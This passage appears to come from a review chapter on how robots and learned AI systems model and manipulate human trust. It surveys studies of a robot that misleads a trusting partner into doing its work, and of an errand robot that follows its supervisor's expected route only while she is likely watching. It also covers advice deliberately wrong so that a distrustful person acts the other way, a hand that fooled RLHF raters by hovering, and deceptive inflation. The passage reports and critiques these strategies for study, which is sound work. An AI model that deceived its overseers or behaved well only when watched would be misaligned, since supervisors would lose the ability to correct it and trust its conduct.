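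Which examples are worth showing depends on how the passenger learns. In a hypothetical case, a passenger thinks the car is equally likely to be pushy or timid, and it is in fact pushy. The two styles produce paths 0.2 metres apart on an empty road and 5 metres apart in a merge. An exact learner is certain that the car is pushy after watching it in either situation, so a car that assumes an exact learner has no reason to prefer the merge. A learner with a tolerance of 1 metre learns nothing from the empty road but is certain after the merge. For a learner who follows the exponential rule with $\lambda = 1$, the belief that the car is pushy rises from 0.50 to only 0.55 after the empty road, but to 0.99 after the merge.

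The car similarly chose a single example for the exact learner from the simulator's 21,216 traffic situations, because every other set of weights it considered would have produced at least a slightly different path in that situation.

### What people learned from the examples

Huang and colleagues showed these examples to 191 people online and kept the answers of the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person saw the examples chosen for one type of learner. For each of six new situations, they then picked which of four paths the car would take and rated their confidence. Confident right answers scored highest and confident wrong answers scored lowest.

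The best examples were chosen for a learner who discards objectives whose paths look too different. They did better than the single example chosen for the exact learner (p = 0.025), but the comparison favours them because the researchers picked this model from five imperfect-learner models after seeing the scores. Most of the other four did little better than the exact model. The number of examples had almost no correlation with people's scores, so showing more examples didn't help in itself.

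A further 33 people saw eight situations picked at random, as if they had ridden in the car for a while. The best teaching examples did not work significantly better than these random ones (p = 0.23). Huang and colleagues found a likely reason in the mistakes people made. People who had seen the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front. When the right answer was to merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merges.

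The researchers then made the car include every type of manoeuvre among its examples and tested this on 63 more people. Examples chosen using both this rule and the imperfect-learner model beat random ones, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Covering every manoeuvre with randomly chosen situations was not enough to do this.

This pattern also shows how genuine examples can mislead. A manufacturer that wanted its car to seem polite could show only clips of it merging behind other drivers. Viewers would then expect the car to merge behind even in situations where it would cut in.

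Later work has tried to model the learner more closely. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) chooses each demonstration based on what the learner probably believes by then, and starts with demonstrations that involve only some of the features. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tested two methods from schoolteaching. While learning how two simulated robots behaved, some of the 39 participants had to explain their predictions, and others had to both explain their predictions and correct a wrong example. Neither method significantly improved participants' predictions, immediately or about a day later.

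Of the 25 people who had to give explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and costs, and only two mostly copied what they had seen before. The 15 also predicted the robots better than most of the others did. This supports the assumption that people try to infer an objective, although the merging mistakes suggest that they also generalise from the manoeuvres they happen to see.

### Showing the decisions that matter most

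A passenger who only has to decide when to take over may not need to know the car's whole objective. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing her the situations where the choice of action matters most. They call a state $s$ critical if

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t,$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value the car assigns to action $a$, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a threshold. The left side is how much the car expects to lose by acting at random. For example, if braking, holding speed and accelerating are worth 9, 10 and 10 on an empty road, the difference is 0.33. If the vehicle in front brakes suddenly and the values become 10, −50 and −80, it is 50.

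Suppose a car's critical states include a red light, a pedestrian on a crossing and an empty crossing. One passenger might refuse to ride in it because there is no need to stop at an empty crossing. Another might accept the ride but notice that the list doesn't include pedestrians who cross the road elsewhere, and be ready to take over if she sees one.

People found the second kind of error hard to spot. Huang and colleagues first tested 72 people on the video game Pong, using hand-made sets of critical states with at most one mistake in each. If the program moved the paddle the wrong way, people trusted it less and were less willing to use it. If the set left out a critical state or included a state that wasn't critical, their ratings did not change significantly. Almost half of the people who saw a faultless set still said they would take over at a critical moment like those the program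 had just handled correctly.

The main study asked 60 people about two neural networks that steered a simulated car. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. They crashed about equally often (once every 700 and 640 time steps), but the less-trained network failed in some simple situations that the other could handle. Each person saw both networks either in ten critical states, in random states, or in a minute of continuous driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take over in a series of new situations.

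Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse network than from the better one. Their ratings of trust and willingness to use the networks also favoured the better one, but not significantly. But they were less inclined than the other two groups to take over from either network, including the worse one, which had gaps in its training. People were rating still pictures, so the results don't show whether anyone would have taken the wheel in time.

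### When the robot knows both objectives and the human does not

So far the car's goal has been for the passenger to learn the truth. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) studied what a robot would do if a person's beliefs mattered to its goal only because they affect what the person does. None of their experiments involved driving, but Losey later worked on cars that use similar reasoning.

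In their two-player game, the human and robot act at the same time in each round, and each tries to maximise its own total reward. The robot knows both reward functions. The human knows only her own and has a prior over the robot's. The robot's best strategy depends on which of four models of the human it uses:

- She already knows its objective. Each player then chooses the best response to the other, which is a Nash equilibrium, and the robot has no reason to signal anything.
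- She will believe any objective the robot likes. The robot picks the belief that suits it best and acts as if she held it.
- She is rational and knows that the robot is taking her beliefs into account. She allows for this when she interprets its actions.
- She is trusting. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, but assumes that the robot acts as if she already knew its objective.

In the terms used for the kitchen robots, the rational human is a pragmatic interpreter and the trusting human is a literal one. A robot facing a trusting human can plan by treating her belief as another part of the world that its actions change.

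Losey and Sadigh illustrate this with a game in which a robot and a human lay a table over two rounds. In each round, either player can fetch up to two plates, but they can't both fetch at once. At the end, each player scores 1 point for every plate on the table, minus a penalty for its own work. The penalty for fetching $u$ plates in one round is $\theta_R u^2$ for the robot and $\theta_H u^2$ for the human, with $\theta_R = 0.2$ and $\theta_H = 0.25$. Both players therefore benefit from having plates on the table, but each scores higher if the other fetches them.

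A robot that wasn't trying to influence anyone would fetch two plates if $2 - 4\theta_R > 1 - \theta_R$, which holds when $\theta_R$ is below 1/3, and one plate if $\theta_R$ were between 1/3 and 1. A trusting human who sees it bring one plate therefore concludes that its cost is at least 1/3. Losey and Sadigh assume that the robot does all the fetching when both players know that both costs are below 1/3. Once the human's estimate of the robot's cost is above 1/3, she fetches two plates herself. The robot ends up with $3 - 0.2 = 2.8$, compared with $4 - 1.6 = 2.4$ if it had fetched all four.

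A rational human sees the temptation. Bringing one plate and leaving her to bring two is better for the robot whenever $3 - \theta_R$ is more than $4 - 8\theta_R$, or $\theta_R$ is above 1/7. One plate therefore tells her only that the cost is between 1/7 and 1. Whether this protects her depends on her prior:

| Robot's model of the human | Robot fetches | Human fetches | Robot's payoff | Human's payoff |
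|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its objective | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Believes whatever it likes | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Rational, all costs up to 1.5 equally likely | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Trusting, same prior | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational, low costs much more likely | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting, same prior | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

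With the even prior, the rational human's average estimate of the cost after seeing one plate is 4/7, and the trusting human's is 2/3. Both estimates are above 1/3, so both humans fetch the rest. The rational human's estimate is wrong for this robot, though it is correct on average across robots that bring one plate. With the prior that favours low costs, the rational human's estimate stays below 1/3, so the robot cannot shift the work to her. The trusting human still rules out every cost below 1/3, and her estimate rises to 0.43. She loses 2 by trusting the robot, which gains only 0.4.

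### Pulling the table the wrong way

Losey and Sadigh simulated a human and a robot pushing a table to a target. Both wanted to get it there, but each also wanted to save effort. The human initially estimated that the robot put a weight of about 0.1 on its own effort, when the true weight was about 5. After each push, she adjusted her estimate to reduce the gap between what the robot did and what she had expected.

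The robot that modelled her as trusting began by pulling the table away from the target. This convinced her that the robot gave little priority to reaching it, so she took over. Although the pull wasted effort, the robot's total cost was lower than under the first two models at every learning rate the researchers tried.

Her cost fell too. Losey and Sadigh describe the robot as misleading her, but her first estimate was so low that raising it initially brought it closer to the truth. If the simulated human did not learn from the robot's actions, however, pulling the table backwards was wasted effort, and the robot sometimes did worse than it would have under the simpler models.

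Ten volunteers then used a keyboard to balance a pole on a simulated cart while a robot also applied forces. In one version the robot always helped, and in the other it tipped the pole at the start so that the person would do more of the balancing. The researchers wrote the second behaviour as a simple rule, so the study tested how people react to such a tactic but not whether a planner would find it.

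People worked significantly more with the second robot, and the pole stayed up for less of the time. On a seven-point scale, they were about equally confident that they understood the two robots (5.45 and 5.05), but they rated the helpful robot 5.60 for sharing their goal of keeping the pole upright and the other 3.45. They were partly right, since the second robot was optimising both for keeping the pole upright and for getting them to do the work. Losey and Sadigh suggest that this could be useful in rehabilitation, where machines often help patients too much.

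### Does a shared objective make a robot open?

The teaching car and the plate-fetching robot both predict how a person will update her beliefs. The car uses the prediction to choose examples that maximise her belief in its true objective, while the robot uses it to choose actions that maximise its own reward. Her belief affects that reward only through the plates she then fetches. If the robot were maximising her payoff instead, it would bring all four plates to the same trusting human, because that gives her 4 and misleading her gives her 2.

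However, a robot that shares a human's objective does not always reveal what it can do. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) studies teams in which the human and the robot receive the same reward but only the robot knows its own capabilities. In one example, the team starts at position 0.6 on a line and has five steps to reach a block at 0, worth 1, or a block at 2, worth 2. In each step, the human can move the team by 0.2 and the robot can move it by 0.1. A capable robot can move either way, while a "confused" one can only move left. The human thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

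If both move right at every step, they reach the better block with no steps to spare, because four steps would take them only to 1.8. If she waits even one step to see which way the robot goes, they can reach only 1.9. Heading right without knowing is worth 0.4 on average and heading left is worth 1, so she goes left. A capable robot does best by going left too, so she never finds out that it was capable. In simulations, hiding ability in this way was optimal less often when the team had more time or the human learned faster.

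Sagheb and colleagues tested the idea on 30 people who shared control of a simulated car online and 13 who stacked blocks with a real arm. Both groups scored higher with robots that hid their ability, and neither clearly preferred one kind of robot. In the block task, people identified the robot's type 48% of the time when it hid its ability and 75% when it revealed it. The revealing robots were at a disadvantage because they were given an extra incentive to show their type even when this lowered the team's score. Participants also made no later decisions about a robot they had misjudged, and hidden ability could do harm in such decisions.

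### Drivers who meet the same car again

The trusting human never learns that the robot has been influencing her, but real drivers seem to adapt, much as observers did when the deceptive arm repeated its deception. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had people share simulated roads with a car that tried to slow them down, for instance by moving into their lane. The car assumed that they would always respond in the same way, an assumption the researchers also attribute to Losey and Sadigh's model. Over 36 encounters, 45 online participants became more likely to pass the car than to yield. Ten people using a steering wheel and pedals also got further along the road by the end, although they had practised to an expert level beforehand.

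The researchers then built a car that also predicted how its behaviour would change a driver's later responses. In a study of 20 drivers, this car kept slowing them down over 30 encounters in each of two road settings, while cars that did not make this prediction lost their influence. Drivers found it harder to predict than a car with random noise added to its controls. An autonomous car can therefore keep influencing people without giving them a particular belief, as long as they remain unsure what it will do.

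Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, put openness and influence at opposite ends of one setting. Their car estimates a driver's belief $\phi$ that it will give way, from 0 (it will insist) to 1 (it will yield). It also tracks her uncertainty $H$, which is 0 if she is sure and largest if she has no idea. It then tries to keep the following cost low:

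$$\beta\,\big[w_e(1-H)^2 + w_d\,\phi^2\big] + (1-\beta)\,\big[w_e H^2 + w_d(1-\phi)^2\big]$$

The weight $w_e$ on uncertainty is much larger than the weight $w_d$ on the direction of her belief. With $\beta = 1$, the car keeps her uncertain and leans towards insisting. With $\beta = 0$, it makes clear that it intends to yield. A third version uses $\beta = 1$ when the car has been failing to merge or she has come to expect it to yield, and $\beta = 0$ otherwise.

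In a driving simulator, 30 people each encountered all three versions 20 times. They increasingly exploited the open car by refusing to let it in. The switching car limited this exploitation about as well as the car that always concealed its objective. Median trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5 for the open car, 3 for the switching car and 2 for the concealing car. The switching car also merged successfully in front of a human driver in a test with real vehicles.

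Mun and colleagues conclude that the car influences drivers by being unpredictable, not by seeming assertive. In a simulation, an openly assertive car held drivers back no better than one that openly yielded. But the researchers had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive otherwise, which largely determines that result. The 30 real drivers never met an openly assertive car, and they might have both given way to one and trusted it.

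## A table-clearing robot whose choice of task changes whether people intervene

People who work beside a household robot can usually stop it, and whether they do depends partly on what they have already seen it do. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a table-clearing robot that takes this into account when choosing which task to do first.

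In their task, a robot arm clears three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. It reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it carry on or steps in and moves the object herself. The team scores as follows:

| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot in the experiments never dropped anything, but participants did not know it wouldn't. Every time they intervened, the team lost points it would otherwise have scored.

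### Trust as a hidden state

Chen and colleagues treat trust as a number $\theta$ from 1 to 7 that the robot cannot observe. The planner keeps a probability for each level and revises it according to whether the person steps in. (Engineers call this kind of model a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.)

Her trust determines $b$, the probability she gives to the robot's succeeding with the object it is reaching for. If success scores $r^S$ and a drop scores $r^F$, she lets the robot continue with probability

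$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-[\,b\,r^S + (1-b)\,r^F\,]\big)}.$$

Her choice between letting the robot try and stopping it is Boltzmann-rational, with $\beta = 1$. For the glass, she is more likely to let the robot try only when $b$ is above 3/4. She stops it 86% of the time at $b = 0.6$ and 14% of the time at $b = 0.9$. For a bottle, the same increase in $b$ only reduces the probability that she stops the robot from 35% to 29%.

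The other half of the model describes how trust changes. After an outcome $e$, such as "the robot moved a bottle" or "the person took the glass", the new level of trust is normally distributed around $\alpha_e\theta + \beta_e$. Chen and colleagues estimated $\alpha_e$ and $\beta_e$ from 76 people who did the task online and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded, and stayed the same or fell slightly when the person stepped in. So when a person intervenes, the robot loses a chance to raise trust as well as the points.

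A model in which trust affected people's choices fitted the data slightly better than one in which it didn't, though it also had more parameters to adjust.

The planner starts with the bottles because that scores more, although it has no instruction to build trust. Suppose watching the robot move the other objects would raise $b$ for the glass from 0.6 to 0.9. The robot would then earn an average of 2.6 points from the glass by reaching for it last, compared with 0.4 by reaching for it first.

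### Fewer interventions

Chen and colleagues compared this planner with one that assumed people's willingness to step in never changed. The second planner went for the most valuable objects first, in the order glass, can, bottles. In an online study with 201 participants, people stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can when they worked with the trust-aware robot. In a study of 20 people with a real arm, nobody in the trust-aware group stepped in for the can, and interventions for the glass were 71% lower. With ten people in each group, that corresponds to two people stepping in instead of seven. The team's total reward was significantly higher with the trust-aware robot in both studies (p = 0.006 and p = 0.004).

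Average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the groups. Early successes raised trust more than later ones, so people who let the other robot take the glass at the start came to trust it much more. The trust-aware robot did better mainly because people already trusted it somewhat by the time it reached for the glass.

A robot that can carry a plastic bottle may still break a wine glass, and the participants had no way to tell whether this one would. The model doesn't separate the two abilities either, because it represents trust as a single number that depends only on the robot's performance. People were right not to intervene in this experiment, but a clumsier robot would also have reassured them by clearing the same bottles in the same order.

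### A robot that is bad with glasses

Suppose the robot drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try is worth $0.1 \times 3 - 0.9 \times 9 = -7.8$ on average, so the person should step in. But they are less likely to step in after the robot has succeeded with several bottles in a row.

Chen and colleagues write that their planner may make the robot fail on purpose when someone trusts it too much. If the robot drops a less important object, such as a bottle, the person will trust it less and be more likely to take the glass themselves. The team misses only the 1 point the bottle would have scored. The researchers did not test this on people, because the robot in their experiments always succeeded.

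In 10,000 simulated runs of the original task, the planner earned a significantly higher reward than trust maximisation, even with a robot that never failed. Maximising trust therefore differs from maximising the team's performance. But the two strategies behaved so similarly in this task that the difference would have been hard to detect in studies as small as the ones with people.

Dropping a bottle on purpose would be a strange way to teach, because it would lead her to the right decision about the glass by giving her a false impression of how the robot handles bottles. Wagner and Arkin's rescue robot would similarly deceive a panicking victim for his own good.

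Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found a less benign version of the same incentive. In their simulation, a robot scans buildings for threats and recommends whether its human partner should wear protective gear. They assumed that a person with little trust in the robot tends to do the opposite of what it recommends. At a trust level of 0.2, she follows its advice 20% of the time, so when she needs the gear, advising her not to wear it gets her to wear it 80% of the time. The robot's planner gave bad advice when trust was low, and each piece of bad advice lowered her trust further.

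Their correction is a bonus for any action that raises trust, and the bonus shrinks as the mission goes on. In their model, trust rises only when the advice proves right, so the bonus in effect rewards accurate advice. If the person could come to trust the robot for some other reason, the bonus would reward that too.

### Acting out a failure

A robot could also show people honestly what it cannot do. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) consider a robot that grasps a cup too heavy for it to lift. If the robot just stops, an onlooker may not know what it was trying to do, or whether its battery has run out. Kwon and colleagues have it mime the rest of the task with the parts that can still move. Its hand stays on the cup while its elbow rises, as if straining to lift it.

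Let $x_f$ be the position where the hand is stuck and $x_d$ the position it should have reached. The planner searches for a sequence of arm positions $\xi_0, \dots, \xi_T$ that minimises

$$c(\xi) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_t \|\xi_{t+1}-\xi_t\|^2,$$

on condition that the hand stays at $x_f$ and the arm hits nothing. The second term keeps the motion smooth. The first term is low when the elbow, shoulder and base move as the hand would have moved:

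$$c(\xi) = -\sum_{b} \|v_b\|\,\|v\|\,(\cos\phi_b)^k$$

Here $v_b$ is the movement of body part $b$, $v$ is the hand's missing movement from $x_f$ to $x_d$, and $\phi_b$ is the angle between them. A higher $k$ gives direction more weight relative to size. With $k=1$, an elbow movement 2 units long and 60 degrees off course counts as much as an aligned movement of 1 unit. With $k=3$, the value used in the studies, it counts a quarter as much.

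More obvious choices for $c$ produced confusing motions. When the planner copied the change in joint angles needed for a successful lift, the elbow went down. When it copied where each body part would have gone during a successful push, the robot swung to the left, because a real push would have straightened the arm and brought the elbow inwards.

Two studies of 60 people each settled the details of the mimed attempts. People preferred a fast attempt followed by a slower return, and preferred three attempts over one. The main study showed 120 people videos of a robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting the cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the mimed attempts and half saw an existing method, in which the robot repeats the action that failed.

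When people ranked four possible goals, 95% of those who saw the mime put the right one first, compared with 60% of those who didn't. People found the cause harder to identify. Out of five possible causes, the right one had an average rank of 1.98 with the mime and 3.02 without it. One of the alternatives, that the robot was too weak, is almost the same as the cup being too heavy, and the method isn't designed to distinguish them.

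The mime therefore helps a supervisor distinguish the robot's goal from its competence. Someone who sees that the robot is trying to lift the cup but can't will lift it for the robot, whereas she might otherwise have given it another task. People who compared the two robots also wanted to help the miming one more and found it more trustworthy. Greater trust in a robot that has just failed could be a worry, but Kwon and colleagues did not test whether people then overestimated what it could do in other tasks.

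The method covers only tasks in which the hand cannot move any further. It would not help the table-clearing robot, whose problem with the glass is its grip, or a robot that cannot perceive what it needs to. A verbal explanation may work better in those cases. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether robotic agents decline tasks they cannot do and explain why. In one example, the robot is told to pick up the warm cup, and a good response is to say that the image doesn't show which cup is warm.

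### Behaving as expected until nobody is watching

Chen and colleagues' robot is designed to get the person to stop intervening. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) goes further by modelling a robot that plans according to whether its supervisor is watching at all.

A robot runs errands in a building, using a map that differs from its supervisor's and is assumed to be correct. It can take the route she expects or a shorter one that, in three of the four tasks, looks impossible on her map. If it takes the expected route, her trust rises by one level. If it takes the shorter route while she is watching, her trust falls and she may stop the robot. If she isn't watching, she learns only that it reached its goal, and her trust rises.

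The less she trusts the robot, the more often she watches. Zahedi and colleagues estimated how often from people's behaviour in their experiment, and the planner then chose as follows:

| Trust level | Chance that she watches | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 72% | Expected route |
| 2 | 64% | Expected route |
| 3 | 52% | Its own shorter route |
| 4 (highest) | 23% | Its own shorter route |

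Over many rounds under these rules, the robot would take its own route about 85% of the time. She would see this in 28% of all rounds and miss it in 57%. Whenever she caught it often enough for her trust to drop to level 2, the robot would take the expected route for one round and then return to its own.

In the experiment, 79 students each supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. They could watch it and stop it if something looked wrong, or label images for extra points instead. By the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for a robot that chose its route at random, and 0.39 for one that always took its own route. Trust in a robot that always took the expected route grew at a rate that did not differ significantly from that for the trust-aware robot.

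The trust-aware robot had an average total cost of 156, compared with 3,170 for the robot that always met expectations. Most of that gap comes from one task, in which the expected route cost 500 and the shorter one 19. In the other three tasks, the expected route cost between 1.3 and 2.1 times as much as the shorter one. The experiment shows that the trust-aware strategy can save effort, but the size of the saving depends heavily on that one map.

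### Honest demonstration or weaker supervision?

These robots were arguably just earning the trust they deserved. The table-clearing robot could carry the glass, so every intervention it avoided would have been a mistake. Its successes were real, and the same planner may lower a person's trust if she trusts the robot too much. Zahedi and colleagues' robot always reached its goal, and the supervisor's map was wrong. Making the robot follow that map forever would waste effort, as would making the supervisor keep watching it.

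However, a supervisor learns from what she sees, and the errand robot chooses to take the routes she expects mainly while she is likely to be watching. Early on, she learns that it takes these routes, and because she has learned this, the robot stops taking them. A robot with a dangerous shortcut would have the same reason to take the expected route at first, so she cannot tell from this behaviour which kind of robot she has. The same was true of the bad robot that checked before opening a drawer as often as the good one did.

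In an earlier paper from the same research group, *To Monitor Or Not*, Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019) describe the danger that a robot that follows a safe plan under supervision may deviate "when the human looks away". Their robot can deliver coffee and a parcel on one tray, which is quicker but might ruin the parcel, or make two trips. They argue that the off-switch game leaves out such cases because it assumes that the robot's only objective is the human's reward. A robot that a company rents out, or that serves several supervisors, may also have reasons to save time.

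They then calculate how much watching would keep the robot to the safe plan. Two trips cost it 17.8, one trip costs 13.54 if nobody is watching, and an interrupted trip costs 26.54. The safe plan is better for the robot if the supervisor watches with a probability of at least

$$\frac{17.8-13.54}{26.54-13.54} \approx 0.33.$$

She could instead inspect the robot's plans before it starts. The robot loses less when it is stopped early, so she must check about 43% of its plans to deter it. But she loses 0.95 per check, compared with 8 for watching the whole delivery.

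People do not find the right amount of supervision straight away. In Sengupta and colleagues' study of 32 graduate students, 18 watched more than necessary in the first trial. Nine watched too little, and the robot took the risky plan. The students' choices moved closer to the optimum over five trials with feedback.

The 33% comes from a different task than the errand robot's, so it isn't directly comparable with the 23% at the top trust level, but it does show a risk. If building trust pushes the rate of checking below the level that deters a harmful shortcut, a robot whose objective favors that shortcut will take it. People can safely watch less only if the robot's objective and its map are both right.

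Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the map is correct. If it might not be, they say, the designer should give the robot some uncertainty and a heavy penalty for failing unobserved, much as work on the off-switch game recommends. The robot would then avoid building complete trust where that trust "may not be warranted". This works only if the robot's uncertainty is realistic, and it doesn't help if the robot's objective is wrong.

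One way to separate the two readings is to ask how the supervisor would react if the designer told her about the strategy. If she knew that the table-clearing robot would start with the bottles to show her how it worked, she would probably be content, and might ask to see it lift an empty glass as well. But she would have good reason to keep watching the errand robot if she knew it would follow her map only until she stopped. By that test, clearing the bottles first is mostly honest demonstration, while the errand robot's strategy weakens supervision even when its shortcuts are harmless.

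The errand robot could instead be honest and explain the difference between the maps, which Zahedi and colleagues' framework allows. She would then expect its shorter route, so the robot would not need to wait until she looked away. The experiment did not include this option, so it does not show whether an explanation saves as much effort as lower monitoring does.

### When people actually take over

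These planners all assume that people's trust rises and falls with the robot's performance, and that people intervene less as they trust it more. Recent studies only partly support these assumptions.

People seem to intervene when a robot is visibly in trouble. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight experienced robot operators supervised simulated robots learning three tasks, producing about 2,000 recorded attempts. They tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress. Their corrections were better than what the robot was about to do in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the task and participant. A robot that moves smoothly towards a bad outcome gives such a supervisor little warning, and her intervention is only weak evidence that the robot was wrong.

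People are slower to react when a system gets worse. In tests of *CRiDiT* (2026), a system for tracking trust while people use AI, participants did not revise their trust on 16 of the 25 occasions when performance dropped. A fixed warning shown each time had almost no visible effect. An experimenter chose when to give the other prompts, so the tests cannot show how well those worked. A robot can also keep people's trust by being attentive, even when it performs badly and hinders them, as *Cognitive Trust in HRI* reported in 2025.

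Greater trust may change how people supervise as well as how much. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, a program that writes and runs software for them. New users interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let it act without approving each step, which new users did in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when needed. A planner that assumed fewer approvals meant fewer interruptions would have misread these users. However, the comparison was not controlled, and experienced users may have set harder tasks.

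Some designers want robots to manage trust more actively. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted trust models to 51 supervisors. Some reacted more strongly to failures than to successes, while others reacted about equally to both. As a next step, the paper proposes a robot that estimates its supervisor's trust and guides that trust towards an "appropriate equilibrium". Whoever sets that equilibrium also influences how often the supervisor will check the robot.

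*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* proposes matching people's trust to what the robot can do instead of maximising trust. Its main concern is people who have grown complacent after many routine handovers. It recommends structured first sessions that show users the robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. For the table-clearing robot, that would mean letting people see how it handles a glass before they watch it succeed with three bottles.

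## A simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object

The table-clearing robot earned people's trust by carrying bottles that it really could carry, but a simulated robot won approval for a grasp it hadn't made. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers were training simulated robots using human judgements of video clips. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects put its hand between the camera and the object, so that on video it seemed to be holding the object. The only first-hand account is a short passage and an animation in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which doesn't report how often this happened or how many people it fooled.

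### Training on human comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the training method. It suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily write a formula for it. A program called the policy controls the robot. People watch pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better clip in each pair. A second program, the reward predictor, learns a score $\hat r$ for each moment of behaviour that explains their choices, and the policy learns by trial and error to raise that score. The predictor assumes that people prefer clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

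$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r_1}{\exp \sum \hat r_1 + \exp \sum \hat r_2},$$

where each sum runs over the moments in a clip. This is the Boltzmann-rational model with $\beta = 1$. If people pick clips that show an apparent grasp 90% of the time, the formula fits best when those clips score $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ more than the others.

The method can work very well. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Developers now use versions of it, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots.

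Christiano and colleagues told the people comparing clips to judge only what they saw. The instruction was sensible, but it meant that nothing outside the picture could affect the score. The researchers allowed for this elsewhere by removing the penalties for large torques from the standard versions of their robotics tasks, because a person watching a video can't see torque.

### Why hovering was good enough

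Depth is hard to judge in a flat video. A hand hovering in front of an object can look nearly the same as a hand grasping it, and when the two look the same, people will approve of them equally. Even if the reward predictor received the exact position of every finger, it would not learn to score hovering lower, because the human choices it was trained on did not distinguish hovering from grasping.

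Hovering may also be easier than grasping. In an invented example, a robot that tries to grasp the object succeeds 60% of the time and visibly drops it otherwise, while a robot that hovers never grasps it but looks successful 95% of the time. Training on approval then favours hovering.

The hand could appear to grasp the object without any intention to deceive. Dragan and colleagues' deceptive arm calculated what an observer would believe and chose a path that would mislead her. The hand's training included no such calculation. Its reward predictor was the closest thing to a model of the observer, but it predicted only which clip she would choose. Through trial and error, the hand reached a position that people approved of, and training made that position more common.

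The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for people to judge depth. They did not change the training method. OpenAI presents this as a solution to "this particular problem", and it would not help with other problems the camera doesn't show, such as a grip too weak to lift the object.

More feedback alone would not have fixed the hand's behavior. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes another failure from the same project, in which a program playing Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth forever instead of trying to win points. This happened because people had stopped giving feedback early in training, and the predictor overestimated the reward in situations nobody had judged. Anyone watching the game could have seen the mistake and corrected it, but people watching the hand would have kept approving of it and believed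 that it could grasp. They would then have had less reason to step in when the hand reached for something breakable.

### When people judge what they cannot fully see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in general when people see only part of what happens. Let $\vec s$ be everything that happens in one attempt at a task and $G(\vec s)$ its true value to the person judging it. She sees only an observation $O(\vec s)$, such as a video or a log. From this she forms a belief $B$, which gives a probability to each thing that might have happened. To her, the attempt appears to be worth

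$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s\,'} B(\vec s\,' \mid O(\vec s))\, G(\vec s\,').$$

For example, suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and hovering is worth 0, and both look the same to her. If she gives a probability of 0.9 to a real grasp, both appear to be worth 0.9. She overestimates the hovering hand by 0.9 and underestimates the grasping one by 0.1. Lang and colleagues define the two errors as

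$$E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}}).$$

Averaging over everything a policy might do gives its true value $J$, its apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$, and its average overestimation $\bar E^+$ and underestimation $\bar E^-$. RLHF selects the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. Compared with the policy that is truly best, the selected one can go wrong in two ways:

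- It shows **deceptive inflation** if it has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better partly because people overestimate it more.
- It shows **overjustification** if it has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower $J$. People underestimate it less, but it achieves less.

The hovering hand is a case of deceptive inflation. Overjustification is less obviously a problem, since it is normally good for people to be better informed. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning, but uses the whole hour to show how much work they did.

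Their theorem says that if the selected policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy is not among those that look best, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-.$$

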